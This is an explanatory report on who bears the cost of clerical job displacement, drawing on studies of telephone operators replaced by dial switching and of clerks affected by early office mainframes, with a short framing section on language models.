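# Clerical automation and who bears the cost of jobs displaced by language models

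## Clerical jobs, exposure and displacement cost

Clerical work means recording, processing, filing and passing on information. Clerical workers include secretaries, typists, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers, receptionists and data entry staff, whom American statisticians group under "office and administrative support". Employers have bought machines for this work for more than a century, including typewriters, dial telephone exchanges, mainframe computers, word processors, cash machines and spreadsheets. Some of these machines added clerical jobs and others removed them.

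Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft letters, summarize files and answer customers. Most forecasts predict that they will affect other jobs more than clerical ones. Manning and Aguirre (2026) reviewed the research in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* and found the largest potential effects in well-paid jobs that require education beyond high school. But these forecasts are about changes to workers' tasks, which may or may not leave them poorer.

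### Who holds clerical jobs

About 16.5 million Americans, or one in ten workers, had office and administrative support jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women held about 70 percent of these jobs. They make up over 91 percent of full-time secretaries and administrative assistants, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research.

Almost one in three employed women did clerical work in 1968, compared with about 14 percent in 2024, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men. Women who still do this work are somewhat older than average. In 2025, clerical jobs employed about 18 percent of working women aged 55 to 64 and about 14 percent of those aged 25 to 34. Among men, by contrast, the share is highest for those in their early twenties.

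Most clerical workers do not have a college degree. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, report that the share who were college graduates rose from less than 1 percent in 1950 to 21 percent by 2015. Education levels rose similarly in other jobs, so clerks did not catch up. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that less than a third of sales and administrative support workers have a four-year degree, compared with about two-thirds of management and business workers.

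### The clerical share of employment, 1950 to 2022

Dillender and Forsythe track the whole federal group of office and administrative support occupations. Its share of US employment rose from less than 12 percent in 1950 to a peak of nearly 17 percent in 1980, just before personal computers spread through offices. The share had fallen to its 1960 level by 2016 and to its 1950s level by 2019, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of their research by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

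Other counts give quite different figures. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an issue of the newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming puts the 1980 peak at 12.7 percent and the 2022 share at 6.8 percent. The gap comes mostly from which jobs he counts. He includes financial clerks, typists, secretaries, administrative assistants, and other back-office staff such as proofreaders, data entry keyers and general office clerks.

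The federal group is wider. In the 2019 version of their paper, Dillender and Forsythe list its ten largest occupations, including 2.7 million customer service representatives, 2 million stock clerks and order fillers, and nearly 700,000 shipping and receiving clerks. Together these made up about a quarter of the group in 2016, and many of these workers spend the day on the telephone or in a warehouse. Deming, Ong and Summers report that the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million between 2013 and 2023, largely because online retailers built warehouses. A count that includes these three occupations will understate the decline of office paperwork. The broad share fell by roughly a quarter between 1980 and 2015, while Deming's narrower share fell by nearly half between 1980 and 2022.

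Estimates also depend on the survey used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office, administrative support largest occupation* (2001) puts the group at almost 18 percent of employment in 2000, above the 1980 peak in the census-based series, so joining figures from different counts into one line would be misleading. Dillender and Forsythe's series is better for tracking the long rise and fall, and Deming's for tracking paperwork alone.

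Because the workforce has grown, an occupation's share of workers can fall even when its number of workers does not. In recent years, though, both have fallen in some occupations. Using census records and the annual American Community Survey for workers aged 18 to 64, Deming, Ong and Summers found that the share of workers in office and administrative support dropped by 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 percent in the decade after that. There were also nearly 500,000 fewer secretaries and administrative assistants in 2024 than in 2014.

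### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeping clerk, for example, enters invoices, adds up columns, investigates figures that do not match and telephones customers who have not paid. A machine usually takes over only some of these tasks. The employer then needs fewer hours of the clerk's time for those tasks, which is called the displacement effect.

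Other effects work in the opposite direction. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper, firms may want more of it (the scale effect). The software may also create new work that people do better, such as correcting the entries it rejects (the reinstatement effect). Employment in the occupation rises or falls depending on which effects are larger.

The effect of automation on jobs depends a lot on how far demand can grow. Farming is the standard example of demand that could not keep up. Deming, Ong and Summers point out that output rose quickly as farms mechanized, but people only need so much food, and agriculture fell from more than 40 percent of US employment in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970. They expect health care and education to behave differently, because people want more of both as they grow richer. They also cite a warning by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo about "so-so"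 technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much. Self-service checkout, one example, replaces cashiers but saves too little to create much work elsewhere.

Early office machines added more clerical work than they removed. Typewriters needed typists, and firms made many more documents because each became cheaper to produce. As a result, according to Deming's newsletter, typists and secretaries grew from less than 0.5 percent of US employment in 1900 to 3 percent in 1950.

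Later machines are harder to classify, because the same tool can do a task in place of the worker (automation) or help the worker do it (augmentation). Dillender and Forsythe give the example of mail merge, the word processor function that addresses one letter to many people. An office worker who masters it has time for other things, or the employer may keep fewer office workers. In the model they use, pay for middle-skill workers should rise relative to everyone else's if software mainly makes them more productive, and fall if it mainly takes over their tasks.

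### Routine tasks and the middle of the pay scale

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out which tasks computers can take over, and economists relied on their answer for the next two decades. They called a task routine "if it can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". Adding a column of figures and connecting a telephone call are both routine in this sense. They named bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators among the workers whose calculating and communicating tasks computers had already taken over.

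A task is routine if its rules can be written down, whether or not it is easy or dull. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check are easy for most adults, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing them, so both counted as nonroutine.

Autor and colleagues put the idea into a short equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labor, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labor, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. R and C share a bracket because computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes. Nonroutine labor becomes more productive as the total amount of routine work grows, whether people or computers do it. For example, an hour of a lawyer's work is worth more when the lawyer can search every past case in a minute.

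Employers will therefore pay a person no more for routine work than a computer costs for the same work, so routine pay falls in step with the price of computing. If β is one half and the price of computing drops by 10 percent, routine pay also drops by 10 percent and nonroutine pay rises by about 11 percent. In response, some workers move from routine to nonroutine tasks, and computers do the routine work they leave behind.

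This model assumes that workers move immediately and at no expense to whichever kind of task pays them better, with no unemployment in between. That is reasonable for a study of which skills employers want, but it means the model can measure only one loss, lower pay, and omits much of what happens to a dismissed clerk.

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues compared 140 industries. Industries with a routine share of work 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 points higher in computer use in 1997. The link is statistically significant but explains only about a tenth of the variation between industries. They also found that routine cognitive work, the kind that fills clerical jobs, grew in the 1960s and declined from the 1970s to 1998.

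The theory implied job losses in the middle of the pay scale because rule-following workers, such as clerks and factory operatives, earned middling wages. Many of the worst-paid jobs, such as cleaning, require workers to adapt their movements to untidy surroundings, which computers of the time neither replaced nor much assisted. The best-paid jobs relied heavily on problem-solving and persuasion, which computers made more valuable. Economists call the resulting growth at the bottom and top, with decline in the middle, job polarization.

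Job polarization described the United States well from 2000 to 2010, and less well after that. Deming, Ong and Summers found that between 2016 and 2022 the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of high-paid jobs rose by slightly more than 4. They attributed the stall in low-paid service work mainly to rising wages and a shortage of workers, and only indirectly to technology.

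Language models do not fit the 2003 definition. Programmers write the rules for conventional software in advance, whereas a language model learns patterns from a very large number of examples, so nobody has to be able to state the rule. Autor and colleagues knew of pattern-recognizing software but judged, correctly for the time, that it had played little part in the computer revolution. Such software can now write a contract clause or a business plan, and the line between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer marks what a machine can do. Current forecasts therefore extend to the educated professionals who were among the winners in the older theory.

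### Exposure, displacement and cost

Public debate often runs together three ideas that need to stay apart.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that an AI system could do or speed up. Researchers score it in several ways, but none of the scores is a prediction of job loss. Manning and Aguirre describe exposure as, at best, often a necessary condition for displacement but not a sufficient one. If AI lets a lawyer draft contracts twice as fast, the job's exposure score is the same whether the lawyer takes on twice as many clients or the firm hires fewer lawyers the next year.

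Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the tasks that made it up, because a machine now does the work. It can happen without hurting the person who did the job. For example, a typist loses nothing if she retires when she planned to and her employer does not replace her.

Displacement cost is what a worker loses through displacement: earnings, time out of work, rank, or an opening that no longer exists. It can fall on an incumbent, meaning a person already in the job when the technology arrives, or on an entrant, a person who would have taken up the job later and is usually young. It can take any of these forms:

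- Layoff: the employer dismisses the incumbent. In the studies of job loss that Manning and Aguirre review, whatever the reason for the dismissal, earnings can stay lower for more than a decade, and some researchers have found a higher risk of death.
- Reassignment: the incumbent stays with the employer and moves to other work. Pay may hold up for a time, but the worker can lose rank, or find that years of experience count for little in the new post.
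- Lower pay: the incumbent keeps the job and earns less than before, or less than he or she would have earned. The economists Kogan and Papanikolaou followed individual workers after technical advances related to their occupations and found the largest falls in earnings among the less educated, the older and the more highly paid.
- Early exit from work: an older incumbent leaves and does not find another job, or stops looking. One American study in Manning and Aguirre's review found job losers aged 55 to 64 to be 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.
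- A lost opening: the employer shrinks the workforce by attrition, that is, by not replacing people who leave. No incumbent loses anything, and the entrant has to look for something else, possibly something worse.

The last of these is the hardest to observe. Layoff records can include a date, a name and a previous wage, but nobody keeps a list of the people who would have become typists in 1990. The employment shares above also cannot show who bore the cost of the decline after 1980, since the clerical share would fall whether employers dismissed half a million secretaries or waited for them to retire.

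The claim that language models threaten educated professionals more than clerks raises two separate questions. One is whether exposure to the models falls mainly on educated professionals, and the other is whether they would also bear most of the cost if displacement followed. Evidence on one does not settle the other, and Manning and Aguirre give a reason to expect different answers. They also estimated workers' adaptive capacity, meaning how well people could cope with losing their job given their savings, transferable skills, local job market and age. Workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity were concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs.

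## Telephone operators and dial switching, 1920 to 1940

Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced operators with dial switching in over half of that network. It converted one city at a time, so economists can compare cities that had lost their operators with cities that still had them. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows the women who held the job and also counts the younger women who would have taken it up later. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains why the company took so long to switch.

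### The operator's job and the dial

An operator sat at a switchboard in the local exchange and connected callers by plugging wires into jacks. At busy times, an operator who answered subscribers handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and also wrote the billing tickets. AT&T looked for women with good eyesight, legible handwriting, a pleasant voice and an even temper. The job paid better than factory work, and AT&T hired almost only young, white, American-born women for it. It hired no Black operators until after 1940.

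In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Few stayed long, and in some years 40 percent left. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

Dial switching removed the operator from local calls. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the caller to the right telephone. The final change from switchboard to dial, known as a cutover, took a few minutes. Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

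The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that full conversion to dial removed about two-thirds of operators' jobs. At one exchange it studied, nearly all of the roughly 20,000 telephones had been converted by 1927. The exchange had 244 experienced operators in 1926 and 120 in 1930, although it handled more calls. The number of trainees fell from 74 in 1925 to one in 1927.

The Bureau also calculated that AT&T's operating companies had 69,421 fewer operators in 1930 than they would have needed at the 1921 rate of calls per operator. The next month a magazine misread this figure in the headline *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless*. According to the census, the telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. The 69,421 were mostly jobs that the growing network would have created if calls per operator had stayed at the 1921 rate.

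### Comparing cities by date of cutover

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched to dial all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census. They measured how young women's work changed in each city between the censuses before and after its cutover, and compared this with the change in cities of similar size that had not converted.

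The comparison shows the effect of the dial only if the cutover dates were unrelated to how young women's employment would otherwise have changed. Population was by far the strongest predictor of which cities converted early, and Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for it. Before the cutovers, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities. Managers of regional companies chose the dates, which made some of the timing close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

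AT&T might still have chosen cities where business was about to grow quickly, which would hide some of the damage. Feigenbaum and Gross tested this by controlling for each city's forecast employment growth, based on its mix of industries, and the results did not change.

### Young women who came later

After a city switched to dial, the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated nearly 2 percent of the group's jobs in the city. Because operator turnover was high, the number of women who lost the chance at a first job was several times the number of jobs lost.

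Even so, the share of young women in work did not fall. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it changed by 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. But the estimate is imprecise, and they could rule out a loss of employment as large as the loss of operator jobs only at just above the 10 percent significance level, a weaker standard than economists usually want.

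Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into restaurant work and secretarial work in similar numbers, and the typical pay of their occupations hardly changed. Those aged 16 to 20 moved mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent. That average includes many women who would never have been operators, so the loss was probably larger for those who would have been.

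### Women already at the switchboard

Incumbent operators are harder to trace, because researchers normally match census records by name and most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where users who know an ancestor's maiden name can link her census records from before and after her marriage. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, roughly one in six of those they started with. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss.

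They also matched most of the operators with other working women from the same neighborhood who were of similar age and the same race and marital status. They then compared the gap in outcomes between operators and these neighbors in cities that converted with the same gap in cities that did not.

Operators whose city had converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later. This cut by about a third the number who would otherwise have stayed. The figure is not larger because most operators left within ten years whether or not the dial arrived. The losses also depended on a woman's age when the earlier census was taken:

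| Effect of a cutover by the next census, in percentage points | Aged 16 to 20 | Aged 21 to 25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In work of any kind | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before (women still working) | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

Only the oldest group shows a clear fall in employment. For women under 26, the fall is too small to distinguish from zero in the strictest test, which compares each operator with her own matched neighbors. The move into lower-paying occupations is clearest for women who had been 21 to 25. Across all ages, operators who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would have been in without a cutover.

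Few operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry; a cutover to dial raised the chance of doing so by only about 1 percentage point. According to *Telephone Operators*, an article in the online engineering history ETHW, many operators went on to run switchboards in office buildings. But Feigenbaum and Gross found hardly any increase in such work among the women they traced. They also found that older operators were more likely to move to another town.

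In 1933, Ethel Best of the U.S. government's Women's Bureau reported on a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including 10 in shops and 8 in clerical work. The other 27 had neither. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

### Why there was other work for entrants

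Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the steady employment of young women. One is that the women accepted lower pay. The 1940 census, the first to record wages, shows no sign of this, although the data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. Another is that they pushed other workers out of typing or restaurant jobs, but young women's share of those jobs did not rise.

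The dial created little work for the operators, since the mechanics who maintained the equipment were nearly all men. Telephone service did not become cheaper, and companies often raised their rates after switching to dial. Faster dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

The remaining explanation is that other employers wanted more of these workers. The comparison between cities already accounts for the national growth in office work, so typing and secretarial jobs must have grown by more than the national trend in cities that had switched to dial. Most of this extra growth was in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of doctors hiring stenographers to take patient notes. They suggest that lawyers and doctors may have wanted stenographers earlier but could not compete with the telephone company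 for them.

This explanation rests partly on ruling out the others, and the evidence for it is uneven. Restaurants took more of the young women than offices did, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread of restaurant work into new industries. Outcomes also depended on local conditions. Young women's employment did fall after a cutover in the cities hit hardest in the first years of the Great Depression, and results were also worse in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men.

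Younger women also had less to lose. A woman of 18 who could not become an operator had not spent years learning the switchboard and could train as a typist instead. The skills of a 30-year-old career operator were useful elsewhere mainly on the private switchboards of large firms, hospitals and hotels. These switchboards had about 23,000 operators in 1930, compared with 182,000 in the telephone industry.

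### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic switch in 1889. According to the Richmond Fed, he offered it to the Bell System (AT&T and its regional companies), which did not reply. Bell managers thought that operators gave better, more flexible service and that automatic switching would make customers do more of the work. Small independent companies adopted the switch first. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no worthwhile savings. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

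In their study of the obstacles AT&T faced, Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons for the delay. The first is that almost everything else in the business depended on how the company connected calls. A dial system needed new telephones, numbers, directories and billing methods, and sometimes new buildings. Callers were used to asking for exchanges by name, which a numbered dial could not handle until AT&T added letters to it.

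They express this in a simple model. The company carries out several activities, such as billing, that each depend on one shared task, connecting calls. Doing an activity and the shared task by hand costs 1 − β, where β is the saving from using the same kind of technology for both. If the company automates only the shared task, it saves α/2 on labor but loses β, so the cost becomes 1 − α/2, which is higher than before whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything lowers the cost to 1 − α − β, but the company must pay for new equipment in every activity, so it will wait until the equipment improves or the market grows.

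The second reason is the size of the market. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Manual switching became very expensive in large cities but remained cheap in small ones. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500.

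The slow spread of dial switching helped women entering the workforce more than those already working as operators. AT&T kept hiring in places it had not yet converted, and its operator workforce peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, according to ETHW. But it hired fewer young women. Those aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940. Young women growing up during these decades could see the change coming and choose other work.

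In any one town, though, the switchboard closed overnight. Preparing for a cutover usually took two to three years, which gave companies time to cut staff by attrition. If 40 percent of operators left each year and the company replaced none of them, 64 percent would be gone after two years, close to the two-thirds that the dial made unnecessary. But operators had to answer every call until the last day, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that companies took on extra operators for the changeover. The women who left were probably also the newer ones, which would leave the longest-serving operators to face the cutover.

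### Limits of the evidence

The study cannot show what a displaced operator lost over her lifetime. The census recorded her only once every ten years and did not record her pay before 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross estimated pay from what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940. They could not measure a pay cut within the same occupation, months without work between censuses, or a lost pension. They also could not tell whether a woman who was no longer working had wanted to stop.

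A comparison between cities also misses effects that reached every city equally. If the dial had lowered typists' pay by the same amount across the country, for example, comparing converted and unconverted cities would not reveal it.

Feigenbaum and Gross are fairly confident that their findings apply more widely. They argue that the same economic forces operate in any period, and that most automation today will arrive more slowly than a cutover to dial, giving young people longer to adjust. They also note that operators and would-be operators, as young white women, may have had more jobs open to them than other women did.

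The harder problem for clerical workers today is where new entrants would find work instead. Dial switching automated one task in one industry, but not typing. Growth in typing and secretarial work made up for about a third of the drop in operators' share of young women's jobs, but that occupation has since been shrinking. The closest parallel in the study is the cities with the deepest slumps after 1929, where young women's employment fell.

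## Mainframe computers in large offices, 1954 to 1978

The first American company to run its paperwork on an electronic computer installed one in 1954, three years after the Census Bureau. By early 1958 American organizations had more than 1,000 computer systems. A large system, later called a mainframe, cost more than $1 million to buy or at least $25,000 a month to rent, so only organizations with a great deal of paperwork had one.

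The Bureau of Labor Statistics began to study the effect on clerks almost immediately. Paschell and Willis (1958), in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers*, advised young people on which office jobs were likely to last. Weinberg (1960), in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, reported on 20 offices that had installed large computers between 1954 and 1956. The offices belonged to some of the country's biggest corporations, including seven in insurance and others in electricity, air transport, chemicals, steel and railroads. They averaged about 4,000 employees each.

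### What the computers took over

Companies first computerized large, repetitive jobs such as payroll, customer billing, insurance premium billing and inventory records. Most already did this work with punched-card machines. A keypunch operator recorded each item as a pattern of holes in a card, and tabulating machines sorted the cards, added the figures and printed the results. Only one of the 20 offices Weinberg studied went more or less directly from manual work to a computer.

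The time savings on single operations were large. One insurance office had needed four days to produce 141,000 premium bills, and with a computer it produced 200,000 in two days. A manufacturer that had taken five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees could now prepare one for 4,000 in two days. But these operations suited the machine well, and nobody had a measure of productivity for a whole office.

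Eleven of the 20 companies ranked saving clerical labor as their most important aim. They meant getting more work from the same staff, not necessarily employing fewer people. Some of the extra capacity went into work that had previously cost too much to do. Eight offices used the computer to produce reports that managers had never had, such as profit by product, which added to the clerical workload.

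Paschell and Willis expected clerks in routine jobs to be the most exposed, especially those who sorted and filed records or operated adding, billing and bookkeeping machines. They thought secretaries, receptionists, claim clerks and others who used judgment or dealt with the public were the least exposed. The early installations fit this forecast. In the units whose work went to the computer, a little over 80 percent of employees kept records, did calculations, filed papers or operated office machines, and only about 1 percent did stenographic or secretarial work.

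### How a changeover ran

Weinberg divided a changeover into four stages:

- Feasibility study: a few managers took courses on the new equipment, compared its costs with those of the existing system and decided whether to buy. This took about 16 months on average.
- Preparation: the company waited about 15 months for the manufacturer to deliver. Meanwhile it altered the office, wrote the first programs, and chose and trained the people who would run the computer.
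- Installation and testing: the manufacturer's technicians set up the machine and adjusted it. Few clerks changed jobs at this point.
- Normal operation: some offices ran the old and new methods side by side, in some cases for several months, before they reassigned the clerks whose work had gone.

At 17 companies, the whole sequence took nearly three years on average, with a range of 17 months to five years. An official at one large company said the change "never occurs between Friday evening and Monday morning". It was much more gradual than the cutover from switchboard to dial.

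Managers used the time before computerization to avoid layoffs. Many offices hired fewer people so that they would have vacancies for clerks whose jobs disappeared. Some scheduled overtime in the affected unit instead of filling empty posts. Others hired temporary staff, particularly married women, and later gave those posts to permanent employees. One insurance company placed young women and men likely to be drafted into the army in units that it planned to computerize next, because it expected them to leave anyway.

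Most companies also told employees that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut because of the computer. In the seven offices with unions, contracts usually gave longer-serving employees some priority in transfers and layoffs. The most generous terms were at a railroad, where a displaced employee kept the same pay for up to five years, depending on length of service.

### What happened to 2,800 employees

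Weinberg's team used personnel records from 18 of the offices to follow everyone in the units that lost work to the computer, from six months before installation to one year after. This is what had happened to 2,808 employees by the end of the period:

| Outcome, percent of employees | All | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 53 | 49 | 68 |
| New position in the same unit | 20 | 21 | 14 |
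| Moved to another unit, not the computer unit | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Moved to the computer unit | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Quit | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| Retired or died | 1 | under 1 | 6 |
| On leave, discharged or laid off | 2 | 3 | under 1 |

The companies laid off nine people, all of them under 45. Altogether, nearly a third of the employees changed position and about 15 percent left. The affected units ended the period about 25 percent smaller.

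Of the employees who stayed with their companies, 31 percent moved to a higher grade and only 1 percent to a lower one. Some of the promotions would have happened without the computer. The few downgraded employees often kept their old pay, as did a tabulating-machine operator with 23 years' service whose new clerical job ranked several grades lower. Supervisors were harder to place. About 5 percent of them went into routine clerical or machine work, which probably lowered their standing in the office even when their pay did not fall.

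### Attrition and the people never hired

The offices lost a quarter of these jobs with almost no layoffs. For example, at the rates Weinberg found, the computer removes 25 posts from a unit of 100. About 15 people leave during the 18 months, mostly for reasons unrelated to the computer. The manager moves about 12 others elsewhere in the company and hires about two new people, which leaves 75.

Hardly anyone in the unit is out of work, but the company is hiring 25 fewer people than it would have without the computer, one for each post the computer removed. The manager would have replaced all 15 people who left but is hiring only two, which accounts for 13. The other 12 would have filled vacancies elsewhere in the company that went instead to the 12 clerks who moved.

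In the example, every transferred clerk filled a real vacancy, but this did not always happen. At one company, some departments accepted people they did not particularly need because the president had promised no layoffs. Still, the usual method was to reduce hiring, which moved most of the displacement cost from existing employees to people trying to enter clerical work.

Three-quarters of those who left had quit, and many were young women who, Weinberg presumed, were leaving to become housewives. Ordinarily, their replacements would probably have been mostly young women just out of high school. Nobody recorded what the women who were not hired did instead. They may have lost little in the 1950s, when clerical employment was growing faster than the workforce and other offices were hiring.

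The method also depended on computerizing only a small part of the office at a time. The affected units held about 5 percent of office employees. In an office of 4,000, that was about 200 people, and the computer eliminated about 50 of their posts. If the other 3,800 employees left at the same rate as those in the affected units, the office would have had nearly 600 vacancies in the same 18 months, enough to place two dozen clerks easily.

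If the computer had reached the whole office at once, it would have removed 1,000 posts while only about 600 people left, leaving 400 people without posts. With no hiring, and with people quitting at the rate they did in a boom, attrition alone would have taken a little over two and a half years to shrink the office by a quarter, about as long as an average changeover.

Paschell and Willis noted that employers gave high turnover as one reason for buying computers. That turnover also allowed companies to automate routine clerical work without dismissing people.

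### Who got the computer jobs

The 20 offices created 915 jobs in planning, programming and running the computers. Only 52 of these went to people from the units that had lost work, and most of those 52 had been supervisors, accountants or tabulating-machine operators. Companies filled most of the other jobs from elsewhere in the office and hired 173 people from outside.

| Percent of group | Employees in affected units | All employees in computer jobs | Computer staff hired from outside |
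|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53 | 11 | 10 |
| Aged under 25 | 28 | 19 | 43 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 31 | 45 | 55 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 19 | 26 | 2 |
| Aged 45 and over | 23 | 10 | 0 |
| Did not finish high school | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Finished high school, no college degree | 76 | 53 | 22 |
| College degree | 7 | 42 | 77 |

About 70 percent of the new jobs were in programming and planning. Offices typically filled them with men aged 25 to 34 who had some college education and had worked in accounting or on office procedures. The jobs paid well. At one office, console operators, who ran the computer, earned between $397 and $654 a month, while tabulating-machine operators earned less than $400. Of the employees who transferred into computer work, 83 percent moved up a grade.

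The difference in education only partly explains why offices passed over displaced clerks for computer jobs. More than half the people in those jobs had no college degree. Most offices thought a knowledge of accounting was enough for business programming, and formal training for programmers usually lasted four or five weeks. Many clerks with a high school education could probably have learned the work.

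Women had less chance of getting computer jobs than men with the same education. Managers told Weinberg that women left too often and that operators had to work late shifts. Paschell and Willis found that many employers accepted that women could program but did not want to pay to train them, because so many stopped working when they married or had children. Paschell and Willis advised women that government agencies were more likely than private companies to train them.

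The gains and losses went to different people in the same offices. Clerks in the affected units mostly kept their jobs and pay, but men already in better office jobs received most of the promotions into computer work.

### Older employees

Weinberg paid special attention to employees aged 45 and over, because they would make up a growing part of the workforce in the 1960s. They were safer than younger colleagues. The companies laid off none of them and left about two-thirds in the same positions. Seniority rules and a general reluctance to dismiss people with long service helped protect them.

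Older employees also gained less. Among those who stayed, 19 percent moved up a grade, compared with 35 percent of employees under 45. Some were already near the top of their pay scale, but only 6 of the 644 older employees in the affected units moved into computer work, and no company hired anyone over 45 from outside for that work.

Personnel officials often described older workers as inflexible or slow to learn, though some also valued their reliability and judgment. Weinberg collected cases in which older clerks had done well. One was a 47-year-old correspondent at an insurance company, with a high school education and 28 years' service, whose pay rose from $129 to $162 a week when he became a programmer. The companies supplied these cases, so they show that retraining could work but not how often it would have. Weinberg argued against age limits, and research on learning supported him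 by finding that ability varied widely within every age group. Some older employees did not apply, and one company promised to keep test results from supervisors so that candidates would not fear for their current jobs.

Most of the older employees who left had retired or died. The records do not show whether anyone retired earlier than planned. That may have happened in some places. In its 1959 conclusions, which Weinberg reprinted, a committee of the International Labour Organization listed encouraging older workers to retire among the ways to avoid dismissals.

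### How far the results apply

These were large companies in growing industries during the boom of 1955 to 1957. Weinberg did not know whether enough people would have quit in a recession for offices to shrink without layoffs. Some evidence comes from one company whose business later contracted. At the end of 1958, after the study's follow-up had ended, its managers dismissed some of the employees whose work had gone to the computer, choosing them by seniority and paying them severance.

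The study also followed people for only one year. Some officials said that many reassignments happened later, and most companies planned to put more work on the computer. The count of nine layoffs leaves out temporary staff who were displaced by permanent employees. It also leaves out clerks at competitors that had no computer and may have lost business. The study had no comparison group of similar offices without computers, so it cannot separate the effect of the computer from ordinary changes in staff.

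The nearest thing to a comparison is national clerical employment, which rose by about 15 percent between December 1953 and December 1957. Over the same period, total office employment rose by an average of 7 percent at 17 of the offices. Six of them grew by more than 15 percent, seven grew by less, and four shrank.

This 8-point gap cannot all be attributed to the computer. A 25 percent cut in units that held 5 percent of employees reduces total office employment by only a little over 1 percent. Some of the remaining gap could come from later computer work or from reduced hiring in other departments. But the national figure covers every industry, and Weinberg warned that conditions there were not necessarily the same. His more cautious conclusion, that computers slowed the growth of office employment, is better supported than any estimate of how much they slowed it.

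### Insurance and tax offices in the 1960s

Insurance companies were among the earliest and heaviest users of computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed 410 of them in 1963 for *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry*. By then 253 had computers, and these employed 94 percent of the office workers in the survey. Of 206 companies with computers that gave more detailed answers, about 70 percent reported that the computer had reduced the number of tabulating-machine operators, two-thirds reported fewer routine record-keeping clerks, and just over half reported fewer calculating-machine operators. Nearly half had taken on more keypunch operators, because someone still had to put the data on cards.

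Total office employment kept growing, but growth slowed at companies that had used computers for at least five years, from about 4.2 percent a year between 1954 and 1957 to 2.4 percent a year between 1960 and 1963. At companies that had adopted computers more recently, growth stayed at about 3.5 percent a year throughout.

The slowdown fits the idea that computers saved labor, but the early adopters were also the biggest insurers, which might have been slowing down anyway. The number of policies per office employee gives weaker support. At 17 life insurers that were among the first to buy computers, this ratio fell by 3 percent between 1956 and 1959 and then rose by 2 percent between 1959 and 1962. The measure is crude, since group policies, loans and pension plans each need different amounts of work, but it does not suggest that the first computers made insurance offices as a whole much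 more productive.

Women held 61 percent of the jobs in the insurers' computer units, far more than in Weinberg's offices. The share is higher because the insurance figures include keypunch operators, almost all of them women, and supporting clerks, while Weinberg mostly left out both groups. Only 15 percent of the insurers' programmers and planners were women.

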